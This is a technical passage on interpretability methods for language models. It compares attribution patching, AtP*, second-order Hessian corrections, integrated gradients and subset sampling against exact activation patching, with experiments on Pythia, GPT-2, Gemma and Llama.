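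Checking a ranking's accuracy requires the exact effect of every component, which limited the number of prompts in the comparison. Pythia-12B has 36 layers with 20,480 neurons each, so the seven-token factual prompt has about 5.2 million neuron components. The two prompts are identical before the city's name, so patching the first three positions changes nothing. That still leaves about 2.9 million components to patch for a single pair.

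### Measuring the cost of finding the top components

The study measures how much compute a researcher needs to find and verify the $K$ components with the largest true effects. The researcher first computes the estimates, then patches components one at a time, starting with the highest estimate, until all $K$ have turned up. In units of one forward pass, the total is

$$C(K) = C_{\text{est}} + r(K)$$

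where $C_{\text{est}}$ is the compute for the estimates and $r(K)$ is the worst rank that the estimates give to any of the $K$ components. An oracle that already knew the true order would need only $K$ passes.

For example, suppose nine of the ten most important components are among the first 12 in the estimated ranking, but the tenth is in 400th place. Attribution patching takes about as much compute as four forward passes, and checking each component with exact patching takes one pass, so finding all ten by working down the ranking takes about 404 passes. The one badly ranked component accounts for nearly all of them, while a false positive adds only one.

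To compare methods with a single number, Kramár and colleagues divide $C(K)$ by the oracle's $K$ and take a weighted geometric mean over all values of $K$ up to some limit:

$$\text{relative cost} = \exp\left(\frac{\sum_K \frac{1}{K}\,\log\frac{C(K)}{K}}{\sum_K \frac{1}{K}}\right)$$

A perfect method would score 1. Without the weights, the score would depend almost entirely on large values of $K$, since there are 900 whole numbers from 101 to 1,000 but only ten from 1 to 10. With weights of $1/K$, the two ranges count about equally.

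This score penalizes methods that take a lot of compute before verification starts. Suppose attribution patching and GradDrop both rank every component perfectly on Pythia-12B. Because the model has 36 layers, GradDrop adds the equivalent of about 37 forward passes, even when it reuses intermediate results. Finding the single most important component then takes 5 passes with attribution patching and 42 with GradDrop, while finding the top 1,000 takes 1,004 and 1,041. Averaged over all $K$ up to 1,000, the relative compute is about 1.6 for attribution patching and 4.2 for GradDrop. GradDrop therefore looks much worse on this score, although it adds less than 4% to the passes needed to find the top 1,000.

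Counting forward passes also gives only a rough estimate of running time, because a computer can process many exact patches in a batch. In later experiments by Zhang and colleagues, 1,600 exact patches in batches of 16 took 14 seconds, or less than a hundredth of a second each. When they compared methods, they included the time spent ranking components and moving activations.

### The rival methods

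Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching with four methods that don't use gradients. The simplest, which they call Iterative, measures exact effects one component at a time in random order. For a set of prompts, it alternates between patching every unverified component on one new prompt pair and fully verifying the components with the largest average effects so far. The two steps take equal amounts of compute.

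Blocks, Hierarchical and Subsampling patch many components at once and assume that the joint effect is roughly the sum of the separate effects. Blocks divides the components into random groups, patches each group as a whole, and then searches within the groups with the largest effects. Hierarchical does the same with nested groups. Subsampling patches many random subsets and compares the average effect when a component is included with the average when it is left out.

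To estimate the best Blocks could do, suppose ten components matter, each in a different group, and the effects add up exactly. With $N$ components in groups of size $B$, patching every group takes $N/B$ passes, and searching the ten groups that contain the important components takes another $10B$. Pythia-12B has 86,400 attention components on the 15-token IOI prompt, so the best group size is about 93 and the total is about 1,860 passes. Attribution patching could find the same ten components in 14 passes if it ranked them first.

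Hierarchical needs fewer passes than Blocks when very few components matter. If each group splits into three and only one component has any effect, finding it takes about $3\log_3 N$ passes, which is 31 for the same prompt. But real groups contain many components with small effects. These add up or cancel, so a group's total effect can be misleading.

### Results

Attribution patching found the most important components with much less compute than any of the four alternatives, and the corrected version, AtP\*, improved on it. The three alternatives that patch groups of components also outperformed measuring components one at a time. Kramár and colleagues report the results as curves on logarithmic axes, not in a table.

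The comparison gave the other methods an advantage over attribution patching, which has no settings to tune. Kramár and colleagues tried several group sizes, numbers of levels and sampling rates for those methods, and chose the settings that required the least relative compute.

However, part of attribution patching's advantage on the two designed prompt pairs doesn't come from gradients. The IOI prompts are identical for their first ten tokens, so two thirds of the attention components have no effect when patched. Attribution patching gives each of these an estimate of exactly zero because their patch difference is zero. A random-order search could skip them too if it first compared the two sets of activations. That would make it about three times as fast on this pair, but it would still have tens of thousands of components to patch.

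On the random pair, only the start-of-text token is the same in both prompts, so this shortcut helps little. Attribution patching and AtP\* were only somewhat less effective there than on the designed pairs. Kramár and colleagues take this as tentative evidence that the method doesn't depend on a sharply defined circuit or a closely matched noise prompt. They also think the result makes it more likely that the method works when the replacement activation is zero or an average. But this was a single pair, chosen because the smallest model predicted both texts well.

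For attention components, most of the improvement over plain attribution patching came from the QK fix, which recomputes the attention softmax exactly. This fits Nanda's expectation that attention weights near 0 or 1 would cause errors. GradDrop reduced the number of false negatives or left it unchanged, but because of its extra backward passes, finding the most important components often took more compute than with the QK fix alone.

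Attribution patching did better on neurons than Nanda's guess about MLPs might suggest. Factual recall depends heavily on early MLPs, yet attribution patching found the important neurons with far less compute than the other methods. This may be because the patches were smaller. Nanda's guess concerned circuits in which a few whole MLPs matter a lot, while these experiments patched one neuron at a time.

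Kramár and colleagues also relaxed the target from finding all of the top $K$ components to finding 90% of them. In the earlier example with ten components, this would reduce the total from 404 passes to 16, because the researcher could ignore the component ranked 400th. The curves for Pythia-12B showed that the false negatives of AtP\* were a small minority of the important components. A researcher who wants the outline of a circuit can therefore stop verifying much earlier than one who needs to find every important component.

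On the two prompt sets, attribution patching still did well, especially with the QK fix. GradDrop helped less than on single pairs. Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching only with Iterative and Subsampling here, leaving out Blocks and Hierarchical, which would have to repeat their whole search on every pair. Attribution patching also has to run on every pair but needs only a few passes each time.

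### Weaker results under denoising

Most of these experiments used noising and measured effects by the negative log probability of the correct token. On Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues also plotted true ranks against AtP\* ranks for the logit difference and the log odds, and found that the choice of metric made little difference.

The direction of patching mattered more. On the IOI set, AtP\*'s ranking was notably worse when the researchers measured the true effects by denoising, and they had no satisfactory explanation for this.

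Denoising doesn't always cause this problem, since Nanda used it for the test on GPT-2 Small and found good agreement for heads. The two tests used different models and different noise prompts. In Nanda's pair, each prompt repeats one of the two names, so the model performs the same task in both runs. Kramár and colleagues used noise prompts that name three different people, so denoising starts from a run in which the model has little reason to prefer either of the first two names. The difference in prompts may explain some of the difference in results, but neither study tested this.

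The high accuracy on Pythia is therefore only indirect evidence that attribution patching estimates denoising effects well. A sensible check would be to run exact denoising patches on a random sample of components.

### Choosing a method

Kramár and colleagues base their recommendations on the kind of component and the number of prompts:

| Component | One prompt pair | Set of prompt pairs |
|---|---|---|
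| Queries, keys, values and head outputs | AtP\* | Attribution patching with the QK fix |
| MLP neurons | AtP\* | Plain attribution patching |
| Whole layers or groups of layers | Exact patching, or Blocks if there are too many | Exact patching, or Subsampling if there are too many |

For neurons, AtP\* differs from plain attribution patching only in using GradDrop, since the QK fix applies to queries and keys. The study didn't test whole layers, so its advice for them is more cautious. If a long prompt makes exact patching require too much compute, Kramár and colleagues suggest Blocks for a single prompt pair because its results are easy to interpret. They prefer Subsampling for a set of prompt pairs because each sample can use a different pair.

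How much to verify with exact patching depends on which mistakes matter. A researcher who can tolerate a few false positives may skip it, but one who must not miss an important component should verify the top-ranked components and then run a statistical check on the rest.

These recommendations apply best when, as in the experiments, the prompts are carefully chosen, the components are single heads or neurons, and the metric is based on the probability of the correct token. If the prompts don't elicit the behaviour of interest, no method of ranking components can compensate for that.

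### What the study did not measure

The Pythia experiments tested whether the estimates ranked components correctly, not whether the estimates were accurate in size. If every estimate were half the true effect, the ranking would still be perfect. The results therefore don't support reporting AtP estimates as effect sizes.

Kramár and colleagues also didn't report how common false positives were, and their cost curves don't show it. False positives affected their results only by adding exact patches before the important components were found. Their rate matters much more to someone who skips verification.

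The choice of ground truth affects which components count as important. For a prompt set, a component's true contribution is an average over the prompts, so a component that matters only for one name can score low. If its effect is 3 on one sixth of the prompts and zero on the others, its average is 0.5. Kramár and colleagues saw a few components that responded only to a particular name. They also measured total effects, so a component can seem unimportant if later layers compensate when it changes.

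The study compared the rankings only with exact patching, not with the circuits that researchers had found by hand. Every model tested came from the Pythia family, so the results could also differ for larger models or other architectures. In 2026, Zhang and Wang measured how far the estimates were from the true effects in models from five families, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters.

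## Measuring and correcting the error with second derivatives

Attribution patching would be exact if the metric changed at a constant rate between the clean activation and the noise activation. Syed and colleagues found in 2023 that it often doesn't. For the edges they tested, the estimates correlated only weakly with the exact patch effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and were typically about twice as large. They then gradually moved the activation of one edge with a large error from its clean value to its noise value. The metric rose quickly at first and more slowly later, so the slope at the start overstated the total change.

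A second derivative measures how fast the slope changes. Zhang and Wang use second derivatives to predict how wrong each AtP estimate is and to remove the leading part of the error.

### The second-order term

Extending the Taylor expansion by one term gives

$$I(n) = \hat{I}_{\text{AtP}}(n) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \Phi(\delta), \qquad |\Phi(\delta)| \le \frac{L_3}{6}\,\|\delta\|^3$$

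The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the component's activation on the clean run. Like the gradient, it accounts for everything the model computes after the component. $\Phi$ is the cubic remainder, and $L_3$ is an upper bound on how fast $H$ changes along the straight line from the clean activation to the noise activation. Halving the patch difference halves the AtP estimate, reduces the quadratic term to a quarter, and reduces the bound on the remainder to an eighth.

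For a vector with 4,096 entries, $H$ has almost 17 million entries. The correction avoids building it, because it needs only the Hessian-vector product (HVP) $H\delta$:

1. Run the usual backward pass, but keep a record of its operations so that the software can differentiate the gradient itself.
2. Multiply the gradient by $\delta$ entry by entry and add up the products. This gives the AtP estimate, a single number.
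3. Run a second backward pass from that number, treating $\delta$ as constant. The result is $H\delta$.
4. Multiply $H\delta$ by $\delta$ in the same way, halve the total and add it to the AtP estimate.

In the earlier example, the metric was $2a + b^2 + ab$, and patching $b$ from 1 to 1.5 had an exact effect of 1.75, while the AtP estimate was 1.5. The second derivative with respect to $b$ is 2, so the correction is ½ × 0.5² × 2 = 0.25. Adding it gives exactly 1.75 because the metric has no cubic term.

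Zhang and Wang also turn the quadratic term into a reliability score by dividing its size by the size of the estimate:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\left|\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta\right|}{\left|\hat{I}_{\text{AtP}}\right|}$$

If the cubic remainder is small compared with the quadratic term, $\tilde{R}$ is close to the error as a fraction of the estimate. For $b$ it is 0.25/1.5, or about 0.17. They suggest treating components with $\tilde{R}$ above about 0.3 as unreliable.

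The check of the limit on the remainder used estimates of $L_3$ from Hessian-vector products (HVPs) at the start, middle and end of each patch. The limit held for 82% of head-prompt pairs in GPT-2 Small and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. Three points can miss the place where $H$ changes fastest, which makes the estimate of $L_3$ too low, so the exceptions don't contradict the mathematics. In GPT-2 Small, the exceptions were concentrated in the first layer. The median estimate of $L_3$ fell from 0.065 in that layer to 0.0001 in the last, which fits Nanda's expectation that attribution patching works best near the end of a circuit.

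### When one step is too large

The quadratic term uses the curvature at the clean activation, but the curvature may be quite different further along the path. In the saturated attention example, where a patch moves the score gap from +6 to −6, the attention weight falls by 0.995 and the AtP estimate is −0.03. The quadratic term adds −0.18, so the corrected estimate is −0.21, which is still far too small. The sigmoid is almost flat and almost straight near +6, so both derivatives are small there and barely reflect the steep drop around zero.

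The multi-step version, MS-HVP, divides the patch into $K$ equal steps. After each step it computes a new gradient $g_k$ and a new Hessian-vector product at the partly patched activation, and it adds up the predicted changes:

$$\hat{I}_K(n) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left(\frac{\delta^\top g_k}{K} + \frac{\delta^\top H_k\,\delta}{2K^2}\right)$$

Each step is $1/K$ as long as the whole patch, so its remainder is at most $L_3\|\delta\|^3/(6K^3)$. The $K$ remainders add up to at most $L_3\|\delta\|^3/(6K^2)$, so doubling the number of steps cuts this bound to a quarter.

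| Method | Estimated change in attention weight | Error |
|---|---|---|
| AtP | −0.03 | 0.97 |
| One step | −0.21 | 0.79 |
| Two steps | −1.56 | 0.56 |
| Four steps | −1.04 | 0.04 |
| Eight steps | −0.997 | 0.002 |

Two steps overshoot because the second one starts at a gap of zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. The slope there is 0.25 and the curvature is zero, so the method predicts a further drop of 6 × 0.25 = 1.5. With four steps, the method computes new derivatives at −3, where the curve has begun to flatten.

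Adding higher derivatives would not fix the single-step estimate, because the Taylor series of a sigmoid around $u$ converges only within a distance of $\sqrt{u^2+\pi^2}$. That distance is about 6.8 at a gap of +6 and 3.1 at a gap of zero. A single step of length 12 exceeds it, as does the second of two steps of length 6, but steps of length 3 stay within it.

A single step can also make the estimate worse. If the gap goes from +1.5 to −6, the true change in weight is −0.82 and the AtP estimate is −1.12. The sigmoid curves downward at +1.5, so the correction extends that downward curve over the whole patch and gives an estimate of −3.78.

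### Results in five model families

Zhang and Wang tested seven models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters: GPT-2 Small, two Pythia models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. They used three tasks, which were IOI, factual completion and Greater-Than. In Greater-Than, the model should complete a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. They made the noise prompt by swapping the names on IOI, and by replacing the token at position 3 with a random one on the other two tasks.

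The main measure is the average absolute error for the five heads with the largest exact effects on the log probability of the right token, divided by the range of exact effects. If the exact effects run from −0.2 to 0.8 and the top five estimates miss by 0.18 on average, the error is 18%. The last column shows integrated gradients (IG), an alternative method that averages gradients at several points between the original and patched activations, here ten.

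| Model and task | AtP | One step | Five steps | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.80% | 5.69% | 2.94% | 3.16% |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 16.53% | 9.07% | 6.58% | 6.63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | not run |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Greater-Than | 19.51% | 7.75% | 6.51% | not run |
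| Pythia-410M, Greater-Than | 35.68% | 25.55% | 21.47% | 24.62% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, factual | 41.57% | 35.79% | 32.06% | 31.95% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% | not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% | not run |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% | 63.91% |

On IOI, five steps removed 80% to 84% of the error in GPT-2 Small, Qwen and Llama. In Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error, as it does in the sigmoid example that starts at +1.5. A third-order expansion failed there too. Results improved substantially by the third step, and going beyond ten steps helped little.

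These results are much weaker than the headline claim that a single step reduces the error for attention heads by 72% to 90%. Zhang and Wang present this as a reduction in the top-five error, but the figures match the reduction in the median error over all heads and prompts, which fell from 4.1% to 1.1% in Pythia-410M and from 5.4% to 0.5% in Qwen. For the top five heads, one step reduced the error by between 4% and 62% in 12 of the 14 combinations of model and task, and increased it in one.

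Both sets of results can be right. Most heads change little between the two prompts, so a quadratic describes their effects well, but the heads with the largest effects often have large patch differences, where the higher-order terms matter more. Researchers looking for a circuit care mostly about those heads, so the smaller reductions in error are the relevant ones.

The remaining combination, Gemma-2-2B on Greater-Than, has the largest reduction, from 7.41% to 0.62%. However, it's unclear where these figures came from, because according to a note to the results, the task doesn't work with Gemma's tokenizer, which splits two-digit numbers. The figures are close to the medians for all heads in Gemma-2-2B, which were 7.4% and 0.8%.

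The correction also works when the replacement tokens aren't random. Zhang and Wang tested it on 49 factual prompts in which they replaced one landmark with another, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. A single step reduced the error by 54% in GPT-2 Small and 59% in Pythia-410M.

### Integrated gradients and the error that remains

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed integrated gradients in 2017 to measure how much each input feature contributes to a prediction. The method follows from the fact that a total change is the integral of the slope. For a patched component,

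$$I(n) = \int_0^1 \delta^\top \nabla F_n\big(n^{\text{clean}} + t\,\delta\big)\,dt$$

The integral equals the patch effect exactly. In practice, researchers approximate it by averaging the gradient at $S$ points along the path, which takes $S$ backward passes. Each step of MS-HVP takes two backward passes, so five-step MS-HVP needs as many as ten-point IG.

In the sigmoid example, IG is more accurate than MS-HVP for the same number of passes. With eight gradients, taken at the midpoints of eight equal intervals, IG gives −0.995, which is correct to three decimals. MS-HVP gives −1.04 with eight passes.

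Another version of IG uses the same passes for all components. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov blend the two prompts' input embeddings in five proportions, run the model on each blend and average the gradients. They call this edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes it as a remedy for saturation. Because the gradient is nonzero at the blended inputs, EAP-IG also works with KL divergence, which plain attribution patching can't use.

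EAP-IG changes every activation at once, so it computes the gradient at one component while the others are also partly noised. Adding more integration points therefore doesn't make the estimate converge to that component's patch effect. Zhang and Wang compare their correction with the version that moves one component at a time, which should converge.

At ten backward passes per component, MS-HVP and IG showed no statistically significant difference on seven of nine tasks. MS-HVP did better on IOI, by 0.3 percentage points in GPT-2 Small and 0.2 in Qwen. The tie on Greater-Than in GPT-2 Small is puzzling because the reported errors are 23.33% for MS-HVP and 32.98% for IG, a difference of 9.65 points. Another version of the same comparison gives the difference as 0.16 points, which would fit a tie much better.

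IG's remaining errors of 32% to 64% on factual completion are harder to explain. An integral of the gradient includes every order of curvature, so with enough points, strong higher-order terms can't explain the error. Too few points is also an unlikely explanation, because MS-HVP and IG sample the path differently, yet their factual errors differ by at most 0.5 percentage points. On IOI in Pythia-410M, increasing the number of IG points from 10 to 35 raised the error from 17.26% to 18.47%.

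The appendices don't explain this. The most likely reason is that both methods have nearly converged, but to a different quantity from the one the exact patches measured. For example, the two measurements may have covered different token positions or averaged over prompts differently. The factual results therefore can't show how badly attribution patching handles factual recall. In Gemma-2-2B, IG removes only 11 of the 52 percentage points of error, and the other 41 may not come from linearization.

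The same applies to the claim that MS-HVP's error follows a $1/K^2$ trend on IOI in Pythia-410M. If the remainder were the only source of error, the error would approach zero as $K$ grows, but it levels off at around 18%.

### Local and downstream causes

Zhang and Wang argue that the main source of error is the network downstream of the patched component, so corrections at the component can't be enough. They found that the curvature of the whole downstream computation was 2 to 66 times the local curvature of the activation function, and that local curvature predicted the errors poorly. *GIM* (2025) instead attributes underestimates to self-repair within attention.

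The comparison with local curvature provides little evidence about the QK fix, because it covers the activation functions of MLP neurons, while the QK fix corrects the attention softmax. Most of the experiments also patched head outputs, which come after the softmax and enter the residual stream through a linear map. All the error in the estimate for a head output therefore arises downstream of it, and the QK fix would not change that estimate.

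AtP* is missing from the main results because it works on different components. Zhang and Wang included it in a smaller comparison on Pythia-410M with 20 prompts, where the average error for heads was 4.4% with attribution patching, 2.9% with AtP* and 1.0% with a single HVP step. But they used their own implementation, which they describe as making the softmax linear in the backward pass. Kramár and colleagues' method instead recomputes the softmax exactly. Zhang and Wang also list AtP* as taking no more compute than attribution patching, although its GradDrop step needs a backward pass for every layer.

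The experiment therefore doesn't show that exact softmax recomputation fails on queries and keys, where it is supposed to help. It does roughly indicate how much error the fix leaves, because the fix still uses a gradient for everything after the head's output. When that output was patched, the error for the most important heads on IOI was 15% to 22%. Huang and colleagues' experiments with exact attention also suggest that some error remains.

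For MLP neurons, the same study provides evidence that local error is the larger part. Patching a neuron before or after its nonlinearity has the same exact effect, so any difference between the two estimates comes from that one function:

| Model | AtP before the nonlinearity | HVP before the nonlinearity | AtP after the nonlinearity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 35.2% | 11.7% | 4.3% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 35.4% | 15.6% | 6.2% |

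These are median errors, and the samples of neurons and prompts were not identical. Still, moving the patch past the nonlinearity removes more error than the second-order correction does. The downstream explanation therefore holds for head outputs but not for neurons patched at their inputs. The experiments don't show how much of the error for queries and keys is local and how much is downstream.

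### Flagging unreliable estimates

The reliability score can catch heads whose effects AtP underestimates, such as head 11 of layer 4 in GPT-2 Small (L4H11). On 50 IOI prompts, this head's exact effect was 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads. The AtP estimate was 0.174, which ranked it 27th. A single HVP step raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The reliability score was (0.404 − 0.174)/0.174 = 1.32, far above 0.3, so the head would have been flagged even though its estimate was small.

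The score works less well over a broad sample. Zhang and Wang tested whether it could identify estimates with a relative error above 50% among 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.70, meaning that a randomly chosen unreliable estimate had a 70% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen reliable one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

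A threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the unreliable estimates. It flagged 40% of all components, but only 36% of those had unreliable estimates. These figures imply that it also flagged about 31% of the reliable estimates. With these rates, the AUC would be 0.79 even if the score ordered components randomly on each side of the threshold. The actual AUC was only 0.70, which means that, among flagged components, a higher score wasn't a sign of a less reliable estimate.

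The results look very different when the components are divided into quarters by the size of the patch difference or of the true effect. In the upper three quarters, the AUC was above 0.97 for every model tested. The smallest components probably account for most of the difference. When the true effect and the estimate are both close to zero, tiny errors can produce huge ratios in both the relative error and the score. Unlike the separate AUCs, the overall AUC also compares components from different quarters.

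The higher figure is more relevant to finding circuits, since a researcher can usually ignore components with negligible effects. But nobody knows the true effects before patching, so only the division by patch difference is available in practice, and a component with a large patch difference may still have almost no effect.

The reliability score can also be zero when the AtP estimate is wrong. If an attention gap starts at 0 and rises to +6, the true change in attention weight is 0.498, but the AtP estimate is 1.5. The sigmoid's second derivative at zero is zero, so the score and the correction are both zero, and all of the error is in the remainder.

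Zhang and Wang propose computing attribution patching for every component, then correcting only the flagged ones. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, a threshold of 0.1 gave 91% of the improvement of full correction with 26% of the compute. In three other models, a threshold of 0.3 flagged only 7% to 19% of components and reduced the median error by 10% to 30%. The median is a poor test of selective correction because it may hardly change when most components are left uncorrected.

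It is unclear how much compute selection can save, because the score already contains the quadratic term, and the single-step correction then needs only one addition. Selection makes more sense for choosing which components get several steps, or when a researcher can approximate the score with less compute.

### How much compute the correction takes

Zhang and Wang found that attribution patching on all components of Pythia-410M took 0.8 seconds per prompt, or 2.2 seconds with the single-step correction. A separate second backward pass for each of the model's 384 heads would take much longer, so these times suggest that they used one pass for many components.

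Sharing the pass changes the result. In the example with $2a + b^2 + ab$, the patch differences are 2 for $a$ and 0.5 for $b$. A joint HVP multiplies the Hessian by both differences at once, so each component's correction includes half of the interaction between them:

| Component | Exact effect | AtP | Separate HVP | Joint HVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.5 |
| $b$ | 1.75 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.25 |

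The joint corrections add up to 8.75, the exact effect of patching both components together. But the corrected estimates of the separate effects are wrong, including the one for $a$, which was right before the correction.

With hundreds of components, the interactions between them can be much larger than the term the correction needs, which is each component's own curvature. Zhang and colleagues compared the two for attention heads on IOI in Qwen3-8B, using the combined size of each head's interactions with the other heads. The median ratio of interactions to own curvature was 5.8 with 32 heads and 77.2 with all 1,152.

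The low running time and the high accuracy may therefore come from different calculations. MS-HVP agrees closely with one-component-at-a-time IG, which suggests that the accuracy figures come from a separate Hessian-vector product for each component. If so, the compute grows with the number of components, as it does for exact patching.

Zhang and Wang call ten-point IG infeasible on Llama-3.1-8B because it would take about 25 days per task on one GPU. Yet they ran five-step MS-HVP on the same model, which by their own count needs as many backward passes as ten-point IG. They say that MS-HVP reuses curvature information between steps, but it computes a new Hessian-vector product at each step, so little seems reusable.

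Zhang and colleagues, whose method corrects the estimates with a sample of exact patches, later timed these approaches on single layers of Gemma-2-9B. They corrected 256 of the 14,336 neurons in a layer and compared the time this took with the time needed to patch the whole layer exactly. The error is the total absolute error of all the estimates in the layer, divided by the total size of the true effects.

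| Method | Error on IOI | Seconds, IOI | Seconds, factual | Seconds, subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtP, no correction | 1.474% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| One HVP step, 256 neurons | 1.321% | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Five HVP steps, 256 neurons | 1.313% | 169 | 169 | 170 |
| Four-point IG, 256 neurons | 1.313% | 74 | 73 | 73 |
| Eight-point IG, 256 neurons | 1.313% | 147 | 147 | 146 |
| Exact patching, all neurons | 0% | 125 | 53 | 69 |

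Five HVP steps and eight-point IG took longer than exactly patching every neuron in the layer. Four-point IG was faster than exact patching only on IOI. It matched the accuracy of five HVP steps in less than half the time. This result also shows that IG on selected components is feasible in a 9-billion-parameter model.

Even the single HVP step took about 0.07 seconds per neuron, while an exact patch took 0.004 to 0.009 seconds. Better batching might narrow this gap, but an exact patch needs only a forward pass, and a separate HVP requires differentiating through a backward pass. When the estimate for a component looks unreliable, it is therefore usually faster to compute the exact effect than to correct the estimate.

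## Using a few exact patches to bound and correct the estimates

Researchers who can run only a few hundred exact patches usually run them on the components with the largest AtP estimates. This exposes false positives but leaves lower-ranked components unchecked. Kramár and colleagues use exact patches of random groups to bound how large a missed effect could be. Zhang and colleagues patch a small sample of individual components and use the errors they find to correct the other estimates.

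### Patching random subsets

Checking low-ranked components one at a time is a slow way to find a rare false negative. Pythia-12B has 86,400 attention components on the 15-token IOI prompt, so patching 1,000 of them at random has about a 1% chance of including any particular one.

Subset sampling, which the Pythia study also tested as a rival to attribution patching, patches many components in each run. It includes every component independently with a small probability $p$, patches all the chosen ones together and records the change in the metric. With $p = 0.01$, each run patches about 864 of the 86,400 components, and after 10,000 runs each component has appeared in about 100 of them. The estimated effect of component $n$ is

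$$\hat{I}_{\text{SS}}(n) = \bar{i}_n^{\,+} - \bar{i}_n^{\,-}$$

where $\bar{i}_n^{\,+}$ is the average effect in runs that patched $n$, and $\bar{i}_n^{\,-}$ is the average in runs that did not. The other components appear about equally often in both groups of runs, so on average their effects cancel.

Some noise remains, because the two groups never contain exactly the same mix of other components. If effects add up exactly, the standard error of the estimate on one prompt pair after $m$ runs is about

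$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j \neq n} I(j)^2}$$

The probability $p$ cancels out because larger subsets include each component in more runs but also make each run noisier. Leaving the components with the largest effects out of the subsets does help, since they dominate the sum. Kramár and colleagues therefore use attribution patching to filter out these components first, and then sample subsets of the rest.

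### When effects don't add up

Subset sampling assumes that patching several components together has roughly the sum of their separate effects. To see what happens when this is wrong, Kramár and colleagues give each pair of components a fixed interaction $\sigma_{nj}$, the extra effect of patching both at once. The expected estimate then becomes

$$I(n) + p \sum_{j \neq n} \sigma_{nj}$$

because each of the other components is present in a fraction $p$ of the runs that patch $n$. In the earlier example with the metric $2a + b^2 + ab$, patching $b$ alone has an effect of 1.75, and patching $a$ as well adds an interaction of 1. Subset sampling would estimate the effect of $b$ as 2.25 on average with $p = 0.5$, but as 1.76 with $p = 0.01$.

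A component in a large model can interact with thousands of others. If its interactions add up to 10, the bias is 0.1 even at $p = 0.01$, which may exceed the effect itself. Larger subsets increase this bias without reducing the noise, so smaller ones should work better. Kramár and colleagues used $p = 0.01$ and $p = 0.03$ and found that larger values consistently did worse.

Patching effects in real models depart from additivity. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the effect of patching a set of components is the sum of the separate effects plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more. In their experiment on 1,000 IOI prompt pairs, noising all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while noising only the 26 heads in the IOI circuit lowered it by about 4.7. If the effects were additive, noising the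 other 118 heads one at a time would have to raise the logit difference by about 1 in total.

The same study suggests that interactions matter less when the two prompts are very similar. If a head didn't interact with the rest of the model, noising and denoising would give it the same effect. In GPT-2 Small, the rank correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. It was 0.92 for IOI prompts with swapped names, and 0.51 for IOI prompts with a less similar noise prompt.

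In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) tested additivity more directly, mostly on image classifiers. They set the weights of random subsets of components to zero, fitted one score per component to the results, and used sums of scores to predict the outcome for new subsets. For a network with 2,306 filters, the predictions correlated at 0.74 with the actual outputs when 10% of the filters were removed, and at 0.68 when 15% were removed.

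For a larger network with 22,720 filters, the fitted scores gave a correlation of 0.65 when 5% of the filters were removed, while summing the exact effects of removing each filter alone gave only 0.34. The fitted scores probably did better in part because they include each filter's average interaction with the others, which is the bias term above. This makes them better for predicting joint removals but less accurate as estimates of single patch effects. Zeroing weights is also a more drastic change than swapping activations between matched prompts, so interactions are probably smaller in the Pythia experiments.

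### A bound on the largest missed effect

Subset sampling can give an upper bound on the effect of every component outside the top $K$. Kramár and colleagues start from the hypothesis that a component's effect is at least $\theta$ in size, rather than the usual hypothesis of no effect, and look for evidence that the effect is smaller than $\theta$. They use Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that the groups have equal variance.

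The smallest threshold that the test can reject for component $n$ is

$$\theta_n = \left|\bar{i}_n^{\,+} - \bar{i}_n^{\,-}\right| + t\,s_n$$

where $s_n$ is the standard error of the difference and $t$ depends on the confidence level. For example, suppose the average effect is 0.32 in runs that patch a component and 0.30 in the others, with a standard error of 0.01. At 99% confidence, $t$ is about 2.33 in a large sample, so the bound is 0.02 + 0.023 = 0.043. The bound for the whole group is the largest $\theta_n$ of any component in it.

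Each test doesn't need to be made stricter when there are thousands of them, as is normally done to limit false alarms. The overall bound can be too low only if the bound for the component with the largest missed effect is also too low, which happens at most 1% of the time at 99% confidence.

The resulting bound is loose. If each of 50,000 remaining components had only a tiny effect, the largest estimate would be about 4.4 standard errors from zero by chance alone, and the 99% bound would be about 6.7 standard errors. Halving the bound would take four times as many runs.

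Kramár and colleagues applied the test to Pythia-12B, covering all components outside the top 1,024 in the AtP\* ranking, at confidence levels of 90%, 99% and 99.9%. For a single IOI prompt pair, they found the largest false negative fairly early in the sampling. The set of 120 IOI pairs had no large false negative, and the bound kept falling as they added runs.

The test is especially efficient for a set of prompts because each run can use a different randomly chosen pair. Verifying 1,024 components on 120 pairs takes 122,880 patched runs, while testing 100 random subsets per pair takes 12,000, less than a tenth as many. For a single pair, verification takes only 1,024 runs, and testing 12,000 subsets would take more than ten times as many. But differences between prompts add noise, so a set of prompts may need more subsets in total.

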